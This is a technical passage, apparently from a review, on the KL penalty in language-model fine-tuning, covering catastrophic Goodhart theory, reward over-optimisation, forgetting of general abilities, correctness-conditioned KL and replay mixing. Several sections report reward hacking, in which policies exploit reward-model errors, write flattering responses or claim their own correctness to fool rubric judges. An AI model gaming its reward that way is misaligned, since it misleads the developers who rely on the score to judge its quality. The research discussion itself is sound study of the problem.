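*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether the KL penalty could prevent over-optimisation even in principle. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper models the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error.

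Their first premise is that the error is heavy-tailed on the reference policy's responses. This means that the probability of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s > 0.$$

Gaussian errors fail this test because errors of ten standard deviations almost never happen, while power-law errors pass it because very large errors are rare but still occur occasionally.

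Now build a new policy. Pick a threshold $t$, and raise the total probability of all responses with errors above $t$ to $c/t$, leaving their relative probabilities alone. A fraction $c/t$ of responses now scores at least $t$, so the average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more. When $t$ is large, the cost in nats is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain shrinks to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. This table shows the KL divergence needed to gain about 5 points of proxy reward in this way. The power law has $\Pr(X>t) = t^{-3}$, and the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1.

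| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL cost, power law | KL cost, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2.8 | 26 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.49 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005% | 0.0001 | 2.5 million |

The 5 points could equally have been 500, so the penalised objective has no upper limit, however large β is. The closed-form optimum doesn't exist in this case because its normalising constant $Z$ is infinite.

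A language model could be such a policy. Each token only extends the text, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so suitable token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses.

The last premise is that the true value is light-tailed. A policy that barely diverges from the reference policy then can't have a much higher average true value, since nearly all its responses are the same as before and the few new ones can't be good enough to raise the average much. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for the result, a policy with an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true value than the reference policy.

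This proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. In the third row of the table, the reference policy produces a response above the threshold once in a billion samples, so a normal run would never sample one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training may find other high-scoring policies, including some with more true value. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a target, as an adaptive β does. Their argument, which rests on a toy model, is that once the proxy reward is large, the policy can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses.

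### Light tails and what real reward models look like

If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true value grows without bound as β approaches zero. This difference between heavy and light tails is not specific to KL, since it also appears, under slightly stronger assumptions, when a developer accepts any response that scores above a rising threshold.

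In theory, the KL penalty plays a small role in preventing over-optimisation. It can't fix heavy-tailed reward errors. The guarantee for light-tailed, independent errors holds as the penalty approaches zero, so that guarantee gives little reason to use a strong penalty.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly Gaussian, apart from an ambiguous result for the larger model on random tokens. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but the chat model would write it with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that used it for 1% of responses would raise its average score by only about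 0.02 points while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence from the chat model.

Catastrophic Goodhart seems unlikely with these reward models, but the evidence is indirect. The tests measured scores rather than the errors in them, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

If the errors are light-tailed, the theory predicts that more optimisation keeps helping, yet Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which a reward model is noisy on ordinary responses, with errors twice as spread out as true quality, and perfect on exceptional ones. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But almost all the highest scores come from ordinary responses with large positive errors, so selecting only the highest-scoring responses yields ones at most one standard deviation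 better than average.

Real reward models probably have a worse kind of dependent error, in which the features that raise an output's score also make it bad, as with the long, flattering email. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has. They leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

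### Shortcuts that the reference policy already takes

A policy can also get worse while its outputs remain likely under the reference policy. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ARMOR*, using verifiable rewards for mathematics rather than a learned reward model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on AIME24, a set of difficult contest problems. Its accuracy on the training problems kept rising, but its accuracy on AIME24 rose and then fell.

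They call this over-optimisation, although they report no answer that the reward scored incorrectly. The failure is closer to overfitting. Gao and colleagues suggest connecting over-optimisation and overfitting by treating the score on a finite set of training problems as the proxy for performance on new ones.

Huang and colleagues resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference policy, and varied the KL coefficient β. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 delayed the decline in performance but did not prevent it. With β = 1, the model remained stable but stopped improving. Using the original base model as the reference instead made performance deteriorate quickly.

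They blame reverse KL's small penalty for abandoning old behaviour, described in the previous section. For example, a reference policy might use ten solution methods equally often, one of which is a shortcut that works mainly on the training problems. A policy that uses only the shortcut has a reverse KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, for the whole solution. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023 points, so using only the shortcut increases the training objective if it raises training accuracy by more than 2.3 percentage points.

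At β = 1 the penalty is strong enough to limit useful changes too. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy solves a problem 30% of the time, the optimal policy would solve it only 54% of the time at β = 1, compared with over 99.9% at β = 0.1.

Measurements after 100 further steps fit this account. A larger β sharply reduced the reverse KL divergence but reduced the forward divergence much less. However, the main experiments used the K3 estimator in the loss, and its gradient is that of a per-token forward KL, as described in the previous section. The K2 estimator, whose gradient is that of a per-token reverse KL, failed in the same way, so the direction of the penalty can't be the whole problem.

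ARMOR's remedy gives more direct evidence that losing old solutions matters. In each group of responses to a problem, Huang and colleagues include one "anchor" sample, a correct solution generated by the reference policy. The policy being trained is then rewarded for solutions it might otherwise stop producing. Including wrong solutions from the reference policy made training less stable, because learning from them pushed the policy away from the reference.

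A second change, called mixed optimisation, replaces the policy's probability for each token with a weighted average of the policy's and the reference policy's, with weight α on the policy. This loosens PPO-style clipping for tokens that the reference policy favours. If ε is the clipping limit, the highest probability that an update can aim for becomes

$$(1+\varepsilon)\,\pi_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}.$$

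For example, with ε = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a token with a current probability of 0.10 and a reference probability of 0.40 could rise to 0.14 in one update, rather than only 0.12.

The anchors alone kept training stable, but at a lower level of performance than the full method. Mixed optimisation alone raised the peak on AIME24 from about 37% to over 40%, but performance then collapsed. Compared with the best checkpoint of ordinary training, the two together raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 45.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. With a different base algorithm, the gain was only 1.7 points. The researchers chose checkpoints by their AIME24 scores, which inflates those scores, but the other two benchmarks, which were not used for selection, also improved.

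Anchor samples may be hard to use in RLHF, because ARMOR needs a program to confirm that each anchor is correct. If a reward model chose the anchors instead, it could choose the flattering email every time.

### Why developers dropped the penalty for verifiable rewards

Many recent reasoning models are trained without a KL penalty. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives the clearest reason. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kinds of responses that the reward model scores accurately. A program that checks final answers is just as accurate on unfamiliar responses, so the penalty is not needed for this purpose. Removing it also saves the memory and computation that the reference policy needs.

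*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point, so the KL penalty is unnecessary. A model trained with its final recipe scored 50% on AIME24, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. But the paper attributes that gain to five other changes and doesn't test the removal of the penalty separately.

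The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test. After a first stage of training with β = 0.001, the researchers continued with and without the penalty. The penalty pulled the policy back towards the original model until the divergence was close to zero, and progress on AIME24 stalled. They used β = 0 for all their released models. This is good evidence against anchoring a long run to its first checkpoint, but resetting the reference policy between stages might have avoided the problem.

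Developers sometimes drop the KL penalty for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the policy and the reference policy together did not fit in the memory of two GPUs. A long list of models trained without the penalty is therefore weaker evidence that it is unnecessary than the list's length suggests.

Projects still differ on whether to use the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several that removed it and two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept it and still improved substantially. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty with a corrected estimator and varied its strength by domain, reporting that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics. *LongZero* (2026), which trains models to reason over long texts, still uses the GRPO penalty with rewards for final answers.

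A KL penalty can also be useful when the reward is exactly right. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the penalty's weight β is 0, the objective does not depend on the base model, so every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score, even one that solves each problem in a single bizarre way. Among these policies, a small penalty favours the one that keeps the base model's mix of correct solutions. *APO* (2025) found that a model trained on images and text learned faster without the penalty but later declined, while the penalised model kept improving.

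*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse. That term measured divergence from the policy that generated the current batch, so the result supports limiting each update but provides little evidence about penalising divergence from a frozen reference policy.

### Learned rewards and model judges

The case for dropping the penalty depends on a reward that stays accurate wherever the policy goes. A reward model trained on human comparisons doesn't have this property, and neither does a language model that grades responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as

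$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the judge's combined bias and ε is noise. The biases include favouring long responses, flattery and responses that vouch for their own quality. Training can raise the score by raising $B$, just as it can with a reward model's errors.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers searched for responses that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric, and had a language model grade them again with a prompt designed to catch this trick. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. After 600 steps of one run, all eight responses to a prompt had full marks in 41% of cases, so their scores no longer distinguished between them. Because these scores have an upper limit, the catastrophic case in Kwa and colleagues' theorem cannot occur, but a judge can evidently be badly wrong without heavy-tailed errors.

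*GLM-4.5* (2025) left the KL term out of its reasoning stage, where programs could check most answers. Its later general stage used a reward model trained on human preferences and feedback from other models, and the paper's description of that stage doesn't mention a KL term. In a run on instruction-following alone, performance on a separate benchmark rose along with the reward, and the developers saw no clear reward hacking for about 1,000 steps. That reward combined fixed rules, a reward model and a model that wrote critiques, so the rules may have limited over-optimisation of the two models.

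*Olmo 3* (2025) also trained without a KL term, and its rewards included two scores for general quality. Both rose throughout training, which the paper interprets as a sign that overall quality improved. But these scores were part of the reward, and a training reward also rises during over-optimisation. Ratings from people or from a judge not used in training would be much stronger evidence.

Keeping the KL penalty doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that graded without reasoning first. It tried penalty coefficients (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a much larger gold judge, all five policies had learned to exploit the training judge to a similar degree. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but perhaps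 only by preventing most of the learning.

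## Whether staying close to the reference preserves general abilities

Developers also hope that the KL penalty will protect abilities the reward does not measure. InstructGPT's developers tested this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it without any pretraining text and raised β as high as 2.0, a hundred times the default. They used the pretrained GPT model as the reference policy instead of the SFT model, so the penalty pulled the policy towards the model whose benchmark scores they wanted to recover. Even at β = 2.0, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

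A penalty this strong should keep a policy very close to the reference, which here is the pretrained model. If reward scores under the reference are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the best policy under the penalty has a KL divergence from it of σ²/(2β²) nats, or 0.125 nats for σ = 1 and β = 2. A policy that close to the pretrained model on every prompt would answer most benchmark questions the same way. The trained policy may never have got that close, because it started from the SFT model and had to move back towards the pretrained one. Or it may have got close on the customer prompts used in training but stayed different on the benchmarks. Measuring the divergence separately on the two kinds of prompt would show which happened.

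Three years later, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reported an apparently opposite result in *RL's Razor*. Fine-tuned models forgot more the further they had moved from their starting point, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. If distance determines forgetting, penalising distance should prevent it.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. For each task, they compared SFT with reinforcement learning (GRPO) on the same prompts. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and there was no KL penalty. The SFT examples came from other sources, including DeepSeek-R1 for the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o for the chemistry answers. They measured forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, covering common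 sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction-following and coding. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between accuracy on the new task and performance on the old ones. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing much of the old performance. The loss was worst in mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp drop. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model didn't reduce the loss.

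The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they built a toy version. They trained a small network to recognise clothes in pictures and, when shown a digit, to name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. They then fine-tuned the network on the digit task alone and measured how much worse it got at recognising clothes.

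In the toy version, the forward KL divergence (with the original model as the first argument) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. Changes in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the internal activations 52% to 55%. In the language models, the forward KL explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noisy estimates, which is plausible but untested.

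The researchers also used the toy task to test whether staying close to the original network reduces forgetting. Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 16% for a picture of a 4, and each odd digit 4%. A network that always answers 0 is perfectly accurate, and so is one that answers each even digit 20% of the time. But the first has a KL divergence of 1.83 nats from the original, and the second only 0.22 (with the trained network first). Ordinary SFT trains the network to match its labels, however far they are from the original network's distribution, and one label set in the experiment mapped every even digit to 0. The researchers also drew "oracle" labels from the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the original network, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

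Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation because it usually leaves the model closer to where it started, not because it has any special protection. Imitation can cause even less forgetting with the right examples.

### Why on-policy training ends up nearby

Discarding a policy's wrong answers gives the closest perfectly accurate distribution to that policy. If the policy answers correctly with probability $Z$, the distance between them is $-\log Z$ nats, or 1.2 nats for a policy that is right 30% of the time. With a reward of 0 or 1, the reinforcement learning update points on average in the same direction as imitating the policy's own correct answers. The target of each step is therefore the nearest perfectly accurate policy, whereas the target of supervised fine-tuning is whatever the example writer produced.

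Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this process ends at the perfectly accurate policy nearest the starting point if each step of imitation is carried almost to completion within a suitable family of policies. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. Real updates are also small, partial steps, which changes the result even in a very simple case.

Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, a second correct answer 10% and a wrong answer 50%, and training adjusts one logit per answer with exact gradient steps. The more common correct answer grows faster because the policy samples it more. When accuracy reaches 99%, that answer is about 30 times as likely as the other correct one, up from 4 times. The divergence from the starting policy is then 0.76 nats, compared with 0.64 if the two correct answers had kept their original ratio. SFT on examples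 that all used the rarer answer would have produced a divergence of about 2.2 nats at the same accuracy. Reinforcement learning ends up near the solution closest to the starting policy but doesn't reach it, which may be why the oracle labels did better.

GRPO also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely, while SFT does not. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions and found that the on-policy data made the difference. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that used both correct and incorrect answers forgot roughly as much as SFT.

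*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) explains the same effect differently, using a simulation in which the target had one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy also had two peaks, training with forward KL, as in SFT, took probability from the old peak to cover the new data, and the policy's overlap with the old peak fell by 0.12. Reverse KL, as in penalised reinforcement learning, moved the second peak to the new task and left the first largely unchanged. Reverse KL is usually expected to cause more forgetting because it drops old behaviour more readily. It did so when the policy was a single bell curve, where the overlap fell by 0.70 under reverse KL and 0.64 under forward KL. The simulation gives each peak its own parameters, which makes the old one easier to protect than in a network where every skill shares the same weights. Even so, reverse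 KL began to cause forgetting when the new peak was far enough away.

### Where the relationship weakens

Chen and colleagues also ran a larger comparison on four Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. The target tasks were instruction-following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to make a specified number. Rewards were again 0 or 1, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote the SFT examples. In this table, gain is the rise in accuracy on the target task, and drop is the average fall on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests. Both are in percentage points.

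| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

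The result also holds for open-ended writing, which matters because some earlier findings of no loss relied on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the Llama model's answers to general chat prompts beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time. This rate fell to 0.0% after SFT on Countdown but was 42.0% after GRPO on the same task.

The link between KL divergence and forgetting was much weaker here. Across 18 trained versions of the two smallest models, the correlation was 0.52, so the divergence accounts for only about 27% of the variation in forgetting. This is partly because the tasks have very different scales, with divergences of hundreds of nats on Countdown and often less than 10 on MMLU. Taking logarithms slightly raises the correlation, to about 0.62.

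In every setting Chen and colleagues tested, GRPO had the smallest KL divergence and forgot the least. But they also tried a second kind of SFT, which trained on the starting model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons between the two kinds of SFT, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. KL divergence therefore separates reinforcement learning from SFT reliably, but it's a poor guide to which of two SFT models has forgotten more. Each estimate used only 100 examples, so some of these reversals may be noise.

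The second kind of SFT is also a problem for the oracle result. The starting model's own correct answers are samples from the nearest perfectly accurate distribution, so training on them should cause very little forgetting. Yet the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points after training this way on MMLU. This is probably because training toward a nearby distribution doesn't guarantee that the model stays near its starting point. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt and made two passes over the correct ones, and the model ended up 39 nats from its starting point, compared with 4 for GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass matched or beat ordinary SFT on the target task, with little or no forgetting.

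*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives some evidence that divergence is a warning sign in models that have already had RLHF. During further fine-tuning of such models, reward model scores for helpfulness fell as the divergence grew, and nearly collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token in every model. Scores fell less in larger models.

### Predicting forgetting and preventing it

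None of these results shows that adding a penalty would help. A quantity can predict forgetting because both depend on something else, such as the size and poor direction of the weight updates. The oracle labels reduced forgetting by changing what the model learned, while a penalty leaves the examples or the reward unchanged and discourages the movement away from the reference model that they cause.

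In direct tests, a KL penalty has mostly done little to preserve general abilities. Chen and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty (β = 0.05) and without one (β = 0) and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained the Llama models on instruction-following. The main comparison in *RL's Razor* used no penalty. On-policy training seems to provide most of the protection against forgetting by itself, at least with verifiable rewards.

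SFT causes more forgetting, so a penalty is more likely to show an effect. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) added a penalty when fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial questions (FinQA) and on science. They minimised the usual SFT loss plus λ times the reverse KL from a frozen copy of the original model, measured over the response tokens. They measured general ability as the average score on five benchmarks, which was 78.0% for the original model.

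| Training | Accuracy on the new task | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA, no penalty | 73.4% | 23.6% |
| FinQA, λ = 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2% |
| FinQA, λ = 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3% |
| FinQA, λ = 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6% |
| Science, λ = 0.001 | 81.7% | 62.5% |
| Science, λ = 0.01 | 79.7% | 60.1% |
| Science, λ = 0.1 | 75.9% | 64.3% |

On FinQA, the strongest penalty reduced learning and worsened forgetting. General ability fell to 10.6%, less than half its level without a penalty, and coding accuracy fell from 24.4% to zero. On science, the penalty may have helped slightly, but those runs had no unpenalised control.

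These penalties were small relative to the SFT loss. Suppose the original model gives the next token of an example a probability of 10%, and training raises it to 90%. The SFT loss on that token falls by 2.2 nats. If there is only one alternative token, the reverse KL is 1.76 nats, so the penalty adds only 0.18 at λ = 0.1, which is too little to stop the model from copying its examples. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that λ = 1 or more would preserve general ability, but new-task accuracy was already falling at 0.1, and a stronger penalty would probably reduce it further.

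The direction of the KL is unlikely to explain the failure. In the toy experiment, reverse KL explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 96% for forward KL. That three-point gap is a weak reason to prefer forward KL, though Shenfeld and colleagues describe it as clearly the best predictor.

### Which prompts the penalty covers

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better explanation. GRPO's penalty measures drift on prompts from the current task, while forgetting is a change in behaviour on earlier tasks. Drift on the current prompts indicates forgetting only when the tasks are similar.

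Their theory puts a limit on forgetting in terms of the drift on old prompts. Let $\bar D$ be the average forward KL per token on the old task, with the old policy writing the responses. If rewards on that task vary by at most $B$ and responses have up to $H$ tokens, average performance changes by no more than

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}.$$

The formula does not involve the new task's prompts, but it is too loose to set a target for drift. With a reward of 0 or 1 and 500-token answers, guaranteeing that the score falls by at most 10 points would require a drift below 0.00004 nats per token.

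Luo and colleagues trained models that read both images and text on a sequence of five tasks, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They chose datasets released in 2025 because a model may already have seen the material in older ones, which would make those abilities easier to keep. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards caused substantial forgetting of earlier tasks, and GRPO's penalty on current prompts made new tasks harder to learn without reducing the forgetting. This limits how far the findings of *RL's Razor* apply. The abilities at risk here were newly acquired and may be more fragile than the general knowledge that Shenfeld and colleagues tested.

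The difference in prompts also reconciles the law in *RL's Razor* with InstructGPT's failed sweep. In runs without a penalty, drift on the new task can roughly indicate how much the whole model has changed, because nothing specifically limits drift on those prompts. A penalty on those prompts directly reduces the measured drift, but behaviour on other prompts can keep changing, and the measured divergence is then a poor guide to that change. No experiment has compared the same penalty on old and new prompts within one RLHF run, so this explanation remains an inference.

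One result from Chavan and colleagues fits the idea that staying close to the reference preserves general abilities. A method that restricts which directions the weights can move in kept general ability much better than SFT. It also reduced drift, measured on Wikipedia text unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks, by a factor of two to four.

### When the reward has no ceiling

The type of reward may matter as much as the prompts. A reward of 0 or 1 gives training a natural place to stop, because a prompt has no further effect once every answer in its GRPO group is correct. A policy that starts out right 30% of the time never has to move more than about 1.2 nats from where it started on that prompt.

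A learned reward model nearly always scores one response above another, and GRPO's normalisation turns even tiny differences into full-sized updates. Without a penalty, these updates push the policy towards a single top-scoring response. The reference policy wrote the flattering email 1% of the time, so a policy that always writes it is 4.6 nats from the reference. For a particular long text, the distance could be hundreds of nats. The argument that on-policy training stays close to the reference applies much less to this case.

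*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides some evidence from a learned reward. It reports training three Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, using GRPO and an open reward model for the chat stage. With no KL penalty, average mathematics accuracy fell from 45.9% to 4.1% in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, from 58.6% to 35.0% at 1.7 billion and from 69.8% to 56.0% at 4 billion. These losses occurred although the training was on-policy throughout. The chat stage was three to four times as long as the mathematics stage, so the learned reward may not be the only cause.

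### Penalising only the correct answers

The same researchers propose a more selective penalty, correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL). Let $q$ be the probability that the reference policy answers a prompt correctly and $Z$ the probability that the trained policy does. Write $\pi^+$ for a policy's distribution over its correct answers and $\pi^-$ for its distribution over wrong ones. The full forward KL then splits into three parts:

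$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi) = \underbrace{q\log\tfrac{q}{Z} + (1-q)\log\tfrac{1-q}{1-Z}}_{\text{change in accuracy}} + \underbrace{q\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+)}_{\text{mix of correct answers}} + \underbrace{(1-q)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-)}_{\text{mix of wrong answers}}.$$

The first part charges the policy for becoming more accurate, and the third for changing its mistakes. CoKL keeps only the divergence in the middle part, without the factor $q$. Here is an invented example, with one kind of wrong answer:

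| | Reference | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, by algebra | 20% | 60% | 89% |
| Correct, by geometry | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| Wrong | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Full forward KL (nats) | 0 | 1.03 | 1.29 |
| CoKL (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.87 |

Both policies have become more accurate, but policy A still uses the two methods in their original proportions, while policy B has almost stopped using geometry. The full penalty is similar for both policies and comes mostly from their shared improvement in accuracy, whereas CoKL penalises only policy B.

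This is also why a full penalty holds back accuracy whenever the reference policy is imperfect. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer, the best policy under a full forward KL penalty has accuracy

$$Z^* = \frac{1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}}{2}.$$

Under a full reverse KL penalty, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, as described earlier. For a reference policy that is right 30% of the time, the best accuracy under each penalty is:

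| β | Full forward KL | Full reverse KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 55% | 54% | 100% |
| 10 | 32% | 32% | 100% |

In the experiment with mathematics and chat, the researchers applied every KL penalty only to old mathematics prompts, and put none on the chat prompts. They stored 512 mathematics prompts with eight reference answers each, and CoKL used those with at least one correct answer. This table gives average mathematics accuracy and the chat reward after the chat stage:

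| Penalty on mathematics prompts | 0.6B maths | 0.6B chat | 1.7B maths | 1.7B chat | 4B maths | 4B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| None | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

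CoKL prevented about three-quarters of the decline in mathematics performance in the two smaller models and a little under half in the largest, without reducing the chat reward. But full forward KL preserved mathematics performance almost as well. CoKL's advantage over it was mainly in chat, and was large only for the smallest model. The first training step took about 58% longer with CoKL than without a penalty, because the model also had to write answers to the mathematics prompts.

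The theorem about accuracy doesn't explain this advantage, because it assumes that the reward and the penalty apply to the same prompts. Here the reward applied to chat prompts and the penalty to mathematics prompts. In that situation, a developer would want to pull mathematics accuracy back towards the reference policy's. When the researchers added a term that discouraged falls in mathematics accuracy, performance in mathematics did not consistently improve and the chat reward fell.

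The direction of the KL penalty made a large difference in this experiment, unlike in the prediction results. At 4 billion parameters, the reverse KL penalty left the model far worse at mathematics than no penalty did. However, the researchers chose the penalty strengths on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so a different strength might have avoided this. The chat scores come from the reward model used in training, so over-optimisation could account for some of the gains. The gains are probably partly real, because in a blind check a separate language model's rankings matched the reward model's in 75% of comparisons without a tie.

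The researchers also removed each half of CoKL in turn from the 1.7-billion-parameter run. One half makes the reference policy's stored correct answers more likely, and the other corrects for the resulting push towards higher overall accuracy. The full method avoided 75% of the mathematics loss. Removing the correction reduced this to 73%, while removing the stored answers reduced it to 4%. Most of the protection therefore came from continuing to train on correct answers to old problems.

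## Mixing other training data into the run

In the CoKL experiment, most of the protection came from continuing to train on correct answers to old problems. A developer can do this without a KL penalty, by mixing pretraining text or examples of older tasks into the fine-tuning run. Researchers call this replay.

### What a mixing ratio measures

Papers often describe a mixture with a single ratio, but the ratio can refer to the share of examples, the share of tokens, the weight on a loss or the weight on one of several rewards. These can differ greatly within one run.

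During RLHF, InstructGPT trained on 256,000 of its own responses and on eight pretraining examples for each response. That makes about 2 million pretraining examples, or 89% of the total. Ouyang and colleagues also multiplied the gradient from the pretraining text by a coefficient γ = 27.8. In the SFT stage before RLHF, they used a separate mix with 10% pretraining data.

γ sets how strongly the pretraining text affects each update. If γ stays constant, adding pretraining examples only makes their average gradient less noisy, and four times as many examples halve the noise. With four pretraining examples per response, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, early tests gave better human ratings, but training took several times as long. The researchers chose eight as a compromise, which still doubled the training time compared with using no pretraining text. A γ of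 27.8 doesn't mean that the pretraining text had 27.8 times as much influence as the reward, because the two gradients differ in size before γ is applied.

In supervised training, the length of the examples matters too. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, taught models new facts while replaying answers to general instructions. The new answers averaged about 30 tokens and the general answers about 340. The general answers' share of the mixture depends on the measure:

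| Measure | Share of general answers |
|---|---|
| Examples | 50% |
| Response tokens | about 92% |
| Weight on the loss | 20% |

Shi and colleagues averaged the loss within each answer, so a long answer counted no more than a short one, and then gave the general answers a quarter of the weight of the answers about new facts. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch of the same examples, with no extra weighting, would have given the general answers about eleven times as much weight as the answers about new facts.

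### Pretraining text in an RLHF run

Ouyang and colleagues call their mixture PPO-ptx. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

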